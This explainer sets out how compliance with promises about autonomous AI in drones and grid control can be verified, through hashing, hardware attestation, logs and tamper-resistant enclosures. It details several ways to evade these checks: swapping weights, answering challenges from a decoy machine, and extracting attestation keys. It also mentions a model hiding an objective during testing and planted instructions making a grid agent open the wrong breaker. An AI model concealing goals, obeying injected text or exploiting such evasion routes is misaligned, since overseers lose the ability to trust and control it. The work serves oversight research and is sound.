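# Technical verification of compliance for autonomous AI systems in defence and critical infrastructure

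## What it takes to check a promise about an AI system

Technical verification of compliance means using measurements, cryptography and protected records to find out whether the people responsible for an AI system are keeping a promise about it. The promises covered here concern systems that act without a person directing each step, in places where a mistake can kill someone or cut the power to a city. Governments, armed forces, utilities and AI companies make such promises and back them mostly with documents. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026), a proposal for turning legal duties into checks that software can run, criticises this practice because the narratives organisations write for periodic audits record claims without testing them against evidence. Arms controllers have spent decades on better methods for missiles and nuclear material, but the work on AI is recent. In *Verifying International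 Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of papers on verifying advanced AI from 2023 to 2025, and warned that many of the technologies they surveyed did not exist yet or had never faced a serious stress test.

A military force might promise that a person approves each engagement by an armed drone whose onboard target-recognition software finds vehicles, ranks them and proposes which to strike. A power company might promise that its grid-control agent, an AI program allowed to switch equipment in its network, never opens a breaker outside an agreed list without approval from the control room. A breaker is a switch that disconnects a line or part of a substation, and opening the wrong one can black out a district.

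Both promises are policy commitments, which are rules that limit use, whether they appear in a declaration, a directive, a law or a contract like those behind the Pentagon's disputes with AI companies. Most commitments are too loose to check until somebody turns them into a claim, an exact statement that is either true or false. For the grid agent, the claim might read: "In March, no breaker outside the list opened on the agent's command unless a dispatcher had signed an approval for that breaker in the previous five minutes." The party whose conduct is in question is the prover, and the party that wants evidence of that conduct is the verifier. Baker and colleagues took both words from computer security. For the drone, the prover is the force that flies it, and the verifier may be the defence ministry's inspectorate, an ally or the other side of a treaty. For the grid agent, the prover is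 the power company and the verifier is a regulator.

The prover in both cases is someone other than the company that made the model. *CAVA* (2026), a design for checking what AI agents do in use, distinguishes model makers, who can report on capabilities and safeguards, from the organisation that deploys the model, which owns the production systems and the authority to act through them. A model maker's safety report is therefore not evidence of which breakers the power company has connected to its agent.

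### Compliance, engineering and enforcement

A panel of government experts for the United Nations (2007) described verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. In engineering, verifying a product means checking it against its written specification, and validating it means checking that it serves its purpose in real conditions. Engineers do both largely for their own benefit and mostly before delivery, and the process doesn't require them to suspect anyone of lying. A drone can pass both checks, and its operator can still switch off the approval step the next day. Verification of compliance deals with conduct after delivery, by a prover who may gain from a false answer.

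*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. For example, an evaluation could measure how often the drone's software mistakes a bus for a truck, while verification would confirm whether the drone in the hangar carries the version that the ministry evaluated.

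Monitoring is the continuing collection of observations. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, counts it as part of verification, and the two do overlap in a working regime. The difference still matters in practice, because a control room can store every breaker movement for ten years without anyone checking the movements against the list.

Enforcement begins after verification finds an apparent breach. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance with nuclear safeguards and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Some devices both check compliance and enforce it, such as a lock that keeps an unlisted breaker closed until a valid approval arrives. Baker and colleagues urge caution with these devices because whoever controls them can abuse them, and suggest requiring several parties to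 agree before a device acts. Armed forces would also hesitate to fly a drone that a foreign inspector could disable.

### Weights, hashes and signatures

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them for a particular job. During inference, a computer combines the finished model's weights with an input to produce an output. Two systems with identical weights can still act differently, because their behaviour also depends on the code around the model, its standing instructions and the tools it can use. A verifier who wants to know which system is on the drone has to ask about all of these as well as the weights. The files may run to hundreds of gigabytes, and the prover will usually want to keep them secret.

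A hash function deals with the size by turning data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists as approved on its page *Hash Functions*, returns 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or an entire model. There are far more possible inputs than digests, so different files with the same digest must exist, but nobody has a practical way to find them. *FIPS PUB 180*, NIST's standard for hash functions, bases their security on the computational infeasibility of finding a message that matches a given digest, or two messages that share one. Any change to a message will almost certainly change its digest. Confidence in a hash function may not last, however. NIST deprecated an older one, SHA-1, in 2011 and no longer allows it for digital signatures.

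If the ministry keeps a hash of the software it approved, an inspector can hash the files on the drone and compare the two. A match means that the files are the same. Any change, whether to one digit or to the whole program, produces an unrelated hash, so a mismatch does not show how much the files differ, and every legitimate update needs a new approved hash. A match is not evidence of quality, since a dangerous model can be hashed as easily as a safe one. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), which describes a control layer for AI agents, says that hashes establish identity and expose tampering but "are not third-party certification".

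A prover can also use a hash to commit to a file without revealing it. The power company can give the regulator the digest of its agent's weights in January and keep the weights private. If a dispute arises in June, the company shows the file to an examiner trusted by both sides, who hashes it and confirms that it is the file from January. Harack and colleagues base their two main schemes for checking data centres on such cryptographic commitments.

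A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign, the signer's computer hashes the message into a short digest and combines the digest with the secret key. NIST explained in an early version of its hash standard that signing the digest is usually more efficient than signing the message, because the digest is much shorter. Anyone can then hash the message with the same function and use the public key to test whether the signature fits. If even one character of the message has changed, the test fails. A valid signature on a strike approval therefore shows that someone, or something, with access to the secret key signed exactly that approval. It does not show whether the officer signed it or a script did so under the officer's login.

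### Five claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim | For the drone | For the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is running | The drone took off with the approved software and weights | The control-room server has loaded the approved agent |
| What was recorded | Nobody has altered the mission log | Nobody has altered the switching log |
| Which model answered | The approved model proposed this target from this image | The approved model issued this command from these grid readings |
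| How the system behaves | The software does not propose ambulances as targets | The agent keeps to the list even in faults it has never met |
| Whether a person decided | An officer with the time and information to refuse approved the strike | A dispatcher considered the request and approved it |

Hardware attestation is a statement of which software a machine has loaded, signed with a key held in hardware. It can support the claim that the approved agent is running. It covers one machine at one moment, so it does not cover other computers with access to the same breakers, or anything the agent does once loaded.

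A log can be unaltered and still be incomplete. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying the actions of AI agents, separates what cryptography guarantees from what has to be true of the installation. Its strongest assumption about the installation is that the record is complete. To support this, only the component that carries out actions should have the credentials to do so. For example, if the switching gateway holds the only password to the breakers, no command can bypass the log. But a maintenance engineer who has kept a copy could open a breaker without the log recording it, even though the log would remain intact and signed.

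Knowing which model answered is hard when the model runs on somebody else's computers. In a pilot test for *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, the records listed the same provider name for the model that acted and the model that checked its work, and showed no switch to a substitute. But nobody had archived a fixed copy of the model behind that name, and a provider can change the weights without changing the name. Inference verification aims to close this gap by checking that a declared model computed a given output from a declared input, but it would not show whether the output was any good.

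*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier capture, hash and timestamp all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the prover can later show that its declared work accounts for all of it. That would be strong evidence against undeclared computation. The paper presents the result as raw evidence, which the verifier must still use to establish separately that the declared work was correct and followed the rules.

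Evidence about behaviour comes mostly from tests. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests can show that a capability is present or bound a bias, but cannot show that a hidden objective is absent, because a model that conceals a trait during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. The paper calls an assurance fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. This limit on testing matters less for the grid agent than for more ambitious promises, such as a claim that the drone's software will never pick out a protected vehicle under conditions that no tester thought of. Opening a breaker is a visible act that a separate device can block, whatever the agent's objectives.

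The last thing to check is whether a person approved what the system did. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act into individual checks and lists a manual override and tamper-evident logs as separate items under human oversight. It classes both as controls, which provide assurance about processes, rather than as tests of the system's performance. An inspector who confirms that a dispatcher can take over at any time still does not know whether a dispatcher approved a particular switching operation. A signed approval is better evidence, but a person who signs forty requests a minute is not considering each one.

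CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed inspecting the machine itself through "verification zones". Inspectors would examine only the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those that release a drone's weapons, and leave the rest of the drone closed. If the AI has no path to the weapon, each strike requires a person to act, though that person may still act carelessly. CSET says the technique needs more research before it can be called practical.

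A prover who means to cheat will look for the weakest of these claims, so excellent attestation does not make up for a poor log. Baker and colleagues reason that if a regime rests on several sub-claims and a cheat needs to defeat only one, the chance of catching the cheat is roughly the chance of catching them at the worst-guarded one.

### Five questions for comparing checks with promises

Five questions allow us to compare things as different as a contract clause, a line in a military directive and a cryptographic log: what exactly is claimed, who can check it, what kind of cheating the check must withstand, how soon a breach would be detected, and what happens after one.

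Whether anyone can check a promise depends partly on its wording. The United Nations panel listed precise language among the things detection depends on, and recommended that parties define commitments in terms that somebody can verify. "A person approves each engagement" may mean one approval per weapon, per target or per mission, and it may or may not cover an approval given an hour before the target moved. Harack and colleagues set aside promises about intent because intent cannot be observed. Negative promises such as "never opens" can be checked, but this takes more work because verifiers must account for everything that happened rather than find one instance. They therefore start from declarations, search for omissions, and count whatever is finite. The two examples here are easier to check than most. A grid has a known number of breakers, and opening one changes currents that other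 instruments measure. A drone has a known number of weapons, so a missing missile without an approval is a finding even if the log shows no violation. These checks cannot establish whether the rule was wise, since the agent may respect a list that should never have included a certain breaker.

Many promises can be checked only by the party making them. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what satisfies the law from what an independent party can confirm, since a company may satisfy a statute with its own attestations. They examined 21 governance instruments, and none of the seven they studied most closely gave outside verifiers enough access to check every claim. They acknowledge that their coding involves judgement, but the overall result held when they recoded the disputed cases. Secrecy makes the drone harder to check than the grid agent, because an inspector who can study the drone's software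 may learn how to defeat it. Harack and colleagues rate rules for computation in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect the same effort to improve the prospects only from "very limited" to "limited". The grid agent is probably closer to the data centre case, because it runs on servers in a known building.

Cheating covers a wide range, from a forgotten setting to a state-run deception. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies by how much of that range they exclude:

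- At the lowest of four levels, auditors spend a few weeks with a system and take the company's statements largely at face value.
- At the second level they work for months and rely mainly on direct evidence, which can expose negligence but is less likely to expose fraud.
- The third brings years of oversight with full access to the models, and begins to address deliberate deception by the company.
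- The fourth is meant to let auditors rule out any deception large enough to matter, and only there do hardware attestation and tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure appear.

In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible, and thought the fourth possible by late 2027 if investment began soon. They were assessing audits of an entire company, which is a far bigger job than attesting one server. Their judgement still suggests that a buyer should ask what kind of opponent a given check is designed to withstand. Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, who follows the procedure only where a departure from it might be detected.

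How quickly a violation must be detected depends on the harm it could cause. The UN panel wanted detection early enough to deny the violator the benefit of the breach. For a missile stockpile, that may allow months. But a strike is irreversible in seconds and a grid failure can spread in minutes, so a monthly log review can help punish or deter violations but cannot stop the harm in time. Brundage and colleagues also warn that even a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them.

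A contract may be better than a cryptographic check at attaching consequences to a breach. The panel held that verification deters only if clear and assured consequences follow, and it distinguished honest mistakes, which call for advice and help, from deliberate breaches, which call for a stronger response. A clause that lets a supplier withdraw its model provides a consequence, but the supplier may have no way to detect misuse. An attestation report detects a swapped file within seconds, but this has no effect unless the parties have agreed beforehand what follows from a mismatch. They also need a rule for a prover who declines to answer. In nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can itself count against a state. Baker and colleagues suggest that agreements on AI could treat refusal as a breach of procedure, so that the verifier would not have to prove what the prover is withholding.

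## Proving which hardware and software is running

A regulator cannot establish what is running on the grid agent's server just by requesting the hashes of its files, because the server's own software produces them and a modified program could return the approved hashes. Hardware attestation addresses this by storing and signing the hashes in a part of the machine that ordinary software cannot rewrite. That part is often a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), though some processors have an equivalent built in.

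### From the factory key to the signed reply

The process starts at the factory, where the manufacturer either copies a secret signing key into the chip or has the chip generate one that never leaves it. The manufacturer then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. According to *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023, RFC 9334), a copied key must be protected throughout the factory. Generating the key inside the chip reduces that need, but an attacker might still get the manufacturer to certify the wrong public key. Anyone who compromises this stage can forge evidence from then on.

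In a measured start-up, a short program in read-only memory runs first when the server powers up. It hashes the next program, the bootloader, sends the hash to the chip, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which can do the same for an application. Because the chip receives each hash before the new program runs, a tampered program cannot falsify its own measurement. Nothing measures the program in read-only memory, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. That program and the chip are the root of trust, the parts that everyone has to assume are trustworthy.

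The chip combines the hashes in a register, a small store that returns to a fixed starting value, here zero, whenever the machine restarts. Software can change the register in only one way:

new = H(old || H(component))

H is the hash function and || means "joined end to end". The chip appends the component's hash to the old value, hashes the combination and stores the result. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. A program that starts later can add to the register but cannot remove anything from it. To hide a wrong file, a cheat would have to find extra data that brings the register back to the approved value, and there is no known practical way to do that with a sound hash function.

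The verifier can now ask its question. It sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and the chip signs the nonce and the register together in a message called a quote. The verifier then checks four things:

1. The manufacturer's certificate is valid, so the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The signature fits the quote, so nobody has altered it on the way.
3. The nonce is the one the verifier has just sent, so the quote is not a recording of an older one.
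4. The register matches the reference value.

A signed timestamp can replace the nonce if the machine has a trustworthy clock, but many protected environments have no clock of their own.

### The roles in RFC 9334

Birkholz and colleagues wrote RFC 9334 to give attestation systems a common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as an informational document, outside its formal standards track. It names the roles and the messages between them, and leaves the exact protocol to others. Power-grid control is one of its own examples: equipment that could do physical harm accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation. The roles fit the grid agent like this:

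| Role | Task | For the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The server that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | A checking service that the regulator runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The switching gateway in front of the breakers |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The agent's supplier |
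| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for judging evidence | The regulator |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on results | The power company |

RFC 9334 lets one organisation fill several roles, which is convenient but can make the check meaningless. If the power company both ran the checking service and supplied the reference values, it would be certifying itself, even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

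The document describes two ways for the gateway to get the checking service's result. In the background-check model, the gateway forwards the server's evidence to the checking service and waits for the result. In the passport model, the server obtains a signed result beforehand and presents it to gain access. A drone likely to lose radio contact would need the passport model. It could obtain a signed result before take-off and present it to the weapon-release unit in flight, though by then the result might be hours old. The drone's operator may also hesitate to send the evidence, because a list of firmware versions helps an attacker choose a target. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that in such cases the checking service's own machine should pass attestation before receiving the evidence.

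By default, the relying party does not trust the machine. An unreachable checking service therefore has the same effect as a failed check, and a broken network link could lock the agent out during a storm. The power company needs dispatchers who can take over when that happens. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM specifications, warns against letting the gateway record failures and carry on, since attestations that go into a log nobody reads do nothing for security.

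### Adding the graphics processor and the weights

Large models often run in data centres, on servers that several customers share. Each customer gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but runs under host software that the data centre controls. This host software can normally read and change anything inside the virtual machine. Some AMD and Intel processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory and provide signed measurements of what it loaded, so the customer can check what was loaded without relying on the host software. A virtual machine protected in this way is one kind of trusted execution environment, and the industry calls the approach confidential computing.

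An AI model does most of its arithmetic on a graphics processor or another accelerator, outside the main processor's protection. A quote from the main processor alone would not show where the model ran, so the accelerator needs its own key, certificate and measurements. It also needs an encrypted link to the virtual machine. According to the Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators support a protocol that carries this link all the way into the virtual machine, so the host's operating system never handles the unencrypted data. RFC 9334 treats a computer whose parts each produce evidence as a composite device, in which one part collects the evidence from the others and adds a description of how they fit together.

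The machine's measurements cover the weights only if the designers include them. The software in the protected virtual machine can hash the weights file as it loads and extend a register with the result, as for any other component.

The model's owner can also bind the weights to the hardware by encrypting them and releasing the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe this as a way for a manufacturer to hide the details of its model from customers. Encryption keeps the approved model off unapproved machines, as long as no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere, but the approved machine could still run a different model. The regulator wants to know which model controls the breakers, so the measured hash is more useful to it than the encryption.

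### One swapped file

Suppose the grid agent's server loads five things in order, and R0 is the register's starting value of zero:

```
R1 = H(R0 || H(firmware))
R2 = H(R1 || H(operating system))
R3 = H(R2 || H(agent program))
R4 = H(R3 || H(settings and breaker list))
R5 = H(R4 || H(weights))
```

The regulator's checking service holds the approved R5 as its reference value. An engineer replaces the weights with a fine-tuned version that restores power faster but that the regulator has never reviewed. At the next restart, R1 to R4 are unchanged, but the last step produces a different value, R5′. The gateway requests a quote and forwards it to the checking service. The valid certificate and signature show that the quote comes from a genuine machine, and the correct nonce shows that it is fresh. But R5′ does not match the reference value, so the gateway stops accepting the agent's commands.

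The mismatch doesn't show which file changed, so the server also sends an event log, a list of the components and their hashes, with the quote. The log needs no protection of its own because the checking service can apply the formula to its entries and check whether the result matches the signed register. If the engineer doesn't edit the log, the entry for the weights shows an unapproved hash. If the engineer changes that hash to the approved one, the formula gives R5, which doesn't match the R5′ that the chip signed.

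Resending yesterday's good quote would fail the nonce check, and a computer without a genuine chip would fail the certificate check. But these checks depend on what the designers put in the chain. If they had left out the breaker list, the engineer could have added forty breakers to it and still passed every check.

### Tying an agent's action records to the machine

Many agents also keep signed records of what they do. An entry might list the breaker, the dispatcher who approved the command, the result and the model version. After the engineer's swap, the same program still holds the signing key, so it can keep writing valid entries that name the old model. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the program under suspicion is also the source of the evidence, and proposes linking each record to a hardware quote.

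A TPM quote has a field for data that the requester supplies, normally the nonce. Sokolov fills it with a hash of the recorded outcome and the nonce, so nobody can later attach the quote to a different outcome without breaking the signature. For each action, the reviewer then uses the record to judge whether the action had valid authorisation and, separately, the quote to judge whether the machine was in the approved state.

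Sokolov tested the design with one register reserved for the model. A fresh quote from a machine in the approved state was judged "attested". When Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched, so the verdict was "contested". An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce was judged "expired", and a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote failed the check altogether. The test used a simulated TPM, an invented action record and a placeholder for the model's hash. It therefore shows that the parts of the protocol work together, but not that real hardware would withstand attempts to cheat.

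The design also does not prove that the model produced the output. The chip signs whatever outcome hash the machine's software supplies, so the verifier still has to trust the approved software to take that outcome from the approved model. If the model's output involves random choices, a third party cannot check this by running the same input again. The combined record would still help the regulator identify a command that was "authorised" but "contested", meaning that a dispatcher validly approved it but it came from a machine running the wrong model. That command would look routine in the action log alone.

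### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation in a consumer service since 2024. Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, and Apple promises that nobody else, including its own staff, can see what the user sends. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the user's device checks the servers. Each server has a certificate for keys in its Secure Enclave, a security processor built into Apple's chips. Apple also publishes the measurements of every software release in an append-only log, so it can add entries but cannot remove one unnoticed. The device encrypts its request only for servers whose certificates are valid and whose measurements match the log, so a server with unlisted software cannot read the request.

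Much of the design deals with things a signature cannot cover. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server, and checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple also publishes audit reports on how it sets up and re-checks the servers, including one for the period to the end of April 2026. The servers accept no new code while running and have no remote login for administrators.

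Apple makes the chips, writes the software, approves the measurements and programs the phones that compare them, so it fills nearly every role in RFC 9334. The public log makes this more than self-certification. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can examine what its servers run. The company could still deploy harmful software, but doing so would leave a permanent log entry that outsiders could investigate. Because of the delay, phones may trust a release for weeks before any outsider has seen it.

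Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it would extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions for hardware that Apple does not make. A permanent ledger lists every machine in the Google part of the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a single bad vendor cannot defeat it. Apple still approves all the software. It said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period, so the expansion began without some of them.

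Like the phone, the grid's switching gateway could refuse any server whose measurements are not on an approved list. The drone's software has to stay secret, so a public log would not suit it. A ministry and its allies might share a closed log instead, but fewer people would be able to notice a bad entry.

### Attestation on AI processors in late 2026

Customers can already rent attested AI hardware from large cloud providers, though coverage is uneven. Google Cloud offers protected virtual machines that combine AMD processors with NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors and encrypt the data passing between them. One customer chose them because it needed signed evidence that both processors were running in a trusted execution environment.

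Google's own accelerators, TPUs, are further behind. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two new TPUs on 9 November 2026, of which the TPU 8tx is designed for confidential work. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the system relies on AMD's main processors, which check each accelerator's identity and security settings before letting it reach protected memory. Six days after the announcement, Google had still not published key security details, and its documentation still stated that customers could not attach TPUs to its protected virtual machines. A regulator would need those details before relying on the TPU 8tx for evidence.

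Attestation errors are also a problem at scale. The Trusted Computing Group points out that an AI supercomputer may have hundreds of racks and need almost every component to work. One faulty attestation can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected, and an operator who sees many false alarms will probably be slow to act on a real one. The group also warns that a malicious host can still indirectly learn about or influence what happens inside a protected virtual machine. Running a grid agent on one dedicated server in the power company's own building avoids much of this, but it also gives the party under examination physical control of the machine.

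### Where a matching measurement falls short

A fresh nonce proves that the chip signed recently, but the register's measurements of what the machine loaded may date from the last restart, possibly weeks ago. The start-up register stays the same if someone alters a program in memory after it has started. Apple addresses this by preventing its servers from accepting new code. Sokolov mentions existing Linux tools that measure files and request quotes repeatedly during operation. These shorten the time in which a change could go unnoticed, but a machine's state can still change immediately after it produces its evidence. A server could also load the approved weights and leave them idle while it forwards the grid readings to another model elsewhere. The hash of the agent program helps rule this out only if somebody has read the program and confirmed that it contains no code for doing so.

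A machine can also run the right files and still do the wrong thing. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that establishes an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour. The model can be misused without being changed. For example, instructions hidden in a maintenance report might cause the grid agent to open the wrong breaker while every measurement still matched.

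A match doesn't show that the software is good, so much of the responsibility for checking it falls to whoever approves the reference values. If the supplier provides them, the regulator learns only that the server runs what the supplier intended. That may be enough to catch the engineer, but it doesn't protect against the supplier. The Trusted Computing Group makes the same point about a government forcing a cloud company to install a compromised version, where a hash alone would be meaningless. The hash must be linked to an audit or to software that outsiders can inspect. Examining everything is impossible, so the group favours one trusted audit that many customers share, or publication with a permanent log. The grid regulator could join with others to pay for an audit of a widely used agent, but it would still have to examine the local breaker list itself, because no other utility has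 the same one.

Every legitimate update changes which values the checking service should accept. If each of the five components on the grid server has three approved versions, the single register has 3⁵ = 243 acceptable final values. With the event log, the checking service can compare each entry separately and needs only fifteen hashes. Getting updates approved is harder. If a regulator takes a month to review a supplier's security fix, the company must choose between a vulnerable server and one that fails attestation. Provisional approval for urgent fixes would help, but a dishonest supplier could use it to get a bad version approved. Control over updates to an approved model is also an issue in the court dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

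Finally, the evidence may come from a different machine. A company could run the approved software on one server to answer the regulator's challenges and control the breakers from another. Every signature would be valid, because the quote correctly describes the machine that produced it. Birkholz and colleagues require a secure link between the evidence and the environment it describes. For the grid agent, the approved software could generate a signing key inside the attested server and include the public half in the quote. If the gateway accepted only commands signed with that key, the machine that answers the challenge would also have to send the commands. This works as long as the gateway is the only route to the breakers.

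The drone is harder to verify because the aircraft an inspector sees in the hangar may not be the one that flies the mission. The verifier can accept attestations only from individual chips on an agreed list, rather than from any genuine chip by the same manufacturer, and the weapon-release unit can be designed to work only after it receives a valid attestation. Both measures assume that the signing keys have stayed inside their chips. A force that owns the drone has the time and access to try to extract a key and forge attestations, so some proposals put the hardware in tamper-resistant enclosures.

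## When the party being checked holds the machine

The same signed quote can be good evidence for a cloud customer but poor evidence for a regulator. The customer mostly worries about the host software in someone else's data centre, and Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that trusted execution environments aim to stay secure even if an attacker controls all of that software. The grid regulator worries about the power company itself, which owns the server, keeps it in a locked room and can open the case at any time.

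A prover with the hardware in its own laboratory also has time to buy identical machines and practise on them in private until an attack works, before touching the machine that the verifier is watching. A large cloud company that broke into its customers' machines would risk its whole business if one employee talked, but an air force that cheats on an inspection doesn't face that commercial risk.

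### What the chip makers leave out

A threat model is a designer's list of the attacks that a product should withstand. AMD (2020) published one when it introduced SEV-SNP, a feature that protects virtual machines on its server processors. AMD trusts its own chip and the protected virtual machine, and treats nearly everything else as potentially malicious, including the start-up firmware, the host software and plug-in devices. AMD excluded attacks on the memory of a running machine, which it called very complex and dependent on significant local access and resources. That exclusion was reasonable for cloud customers, but the power company has unrestricted local access to the machine.

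NVIDIA sets a similar limit for its AI processors. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic physical attacks" in the threat model but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". The definition of a sophisticated attack changes as tools get cheaper. In 2025, researchers with physical access to current Intel and AMD servers used equipment costing under $1,000 to obtain secret keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025).

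A prover with such a key can forge a quote that passes every check without running the approved software. The same keys undermined NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors, so attesting the graphics processor as well would not have protected the regulator.

The makers replied that they had never promised to stop this. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left unchanged a statement the company had updated the day before. In that statement, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against attackers with physical access, and that a stronger mode on newer server processors helps against some of these attacks. It also advised anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the owner physically protects the machine. The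 grid regulator can't act on this advice as a cloud customer would, by choosing a provider that guards its machines well, because it can't choose another power company.

AMD's later *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) discloses a different attack that needs physical access. This time AMD had already released fixes for several generations of server processors, even though the attack fell outside its threat model. Makers will evidently go beyond their formal promises when a firmware update can help, but an update can't repair every weakness in an installed chip.

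In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe a signed statement that links a specific attested machine to a named owner. The owner or a fleet manager signs it, not Intel. The July 2026 working draft has no built-in way to revoke a statement early, so the engineers recommend short validity periods, although Intel's own tool defaults to five years.

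*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, shows why this is needed. It argues that ordinary attestation covers the software and its configuration, but not who has custody of the machine or whether anyone has opened it. Without an endorsement from the operator, an attestation quote from a commercial data centre can look exactly like one from an attacker's garage. An ownership statement would help a cloud customer rule out the garage. But for the grid agent, it would only confirm that the server belongs to the power company, which is what worried the regulator.

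### Seals and enclosures

If the chip's own protections can't stop its owner from tampering with it, the verifier can try to control access to the chip. A tamper-resistant case is hard to open, and a tamper-evident one shows signs of having been opened. An inspector might close the grid server's case with a seal whose random pattern is hard to copy, photograph the seal, and compare the pattern at the next visit. With quarterly visits, a breach could go unnoticed for three months. A broken seal also doesn't show what anyone did inside, and the company may well say it opened the case to replace a failed fan.

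Other enclosures destroy the chips' capabilities when somebody breaks in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates these as moderately feasible within one to five years. It rates chip identities based on a private key, or on physical variations unique to each chip, as more feasible, with one to three years of work. Ordinary serial numbers don't stop a determined cheat. Some of these measures would work on chips already in use if inspectors had temporary access to them, while others would require new chips.

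Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that still have to be designed and manufactured. No enclosure can be guaranteed tamper-proof, because nobody knows every tool that a rival state has, so cameras or guards have to back it up. An enclosure sensitive enough to catch a careful intruder may also react to a clumsy technician, and on a grid server the false alarm would erase the keys that the agent needs to operate.

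### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want to put the verifier's checks inside the enclosure. They wrote the proposal for ARIA, a British research funding agency, and call the devices flexHEGs. Each enclosure would hold an AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose "guarantee processor" with an open-source design. It would work roughly like this:

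1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all data and instructions going in and out, along with part of the chip's internal state.
2. It checks a claim about the work and signs the answer. The answer can be as coarse as "this model took less than a given amount of computation to train", so the prover need not reveal the exact amount.
3. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can exchange encrypted and signed messages, which allows claims about work spread over many chips.
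4. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also disable the AI chip permanently.

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely. For the grid agent, the guarantee processor could in principle sign only outputs that came from the approved weights. The switching gateway would reject any other output, so the company could no longer leave the approved model idle and run another in its place.

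The device can also enforce rules. It might block any model that lacks certain safeguards, or stop working altogether without a current licence. The chip's owner alone could set the rules, or a group of states might have to agree on them. To keep the devices up to date, the designers suggest that a chip could stop working unless it receives new firmware regularly, for example every three months. For a power company, this means that a dispute over an update could shut down the agent, just as a fault could.

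Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. They also acknowledge that flexHEGs could govern only frontier AI, which requires large numbers of advanced chips. A drone's target-recognition software may run on much more ordinary hardware. The system also works only if the enclosure and the guarantee processor are built as specified, so the parties would have to monitor the supply chain for both.

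### Inspecting the electronics, and the precedent of warheads

Both sides could try to verify that honesty by examining the chips. They would agree on an open design, pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare the scans with the design. Baker and colleagues treat the comparison as an open research problem. If the examination destroys the chip, it gives evidence only about the batch, not about any particular chip that goes into service. Researchers have also shown that sabotage during manufacture can be nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

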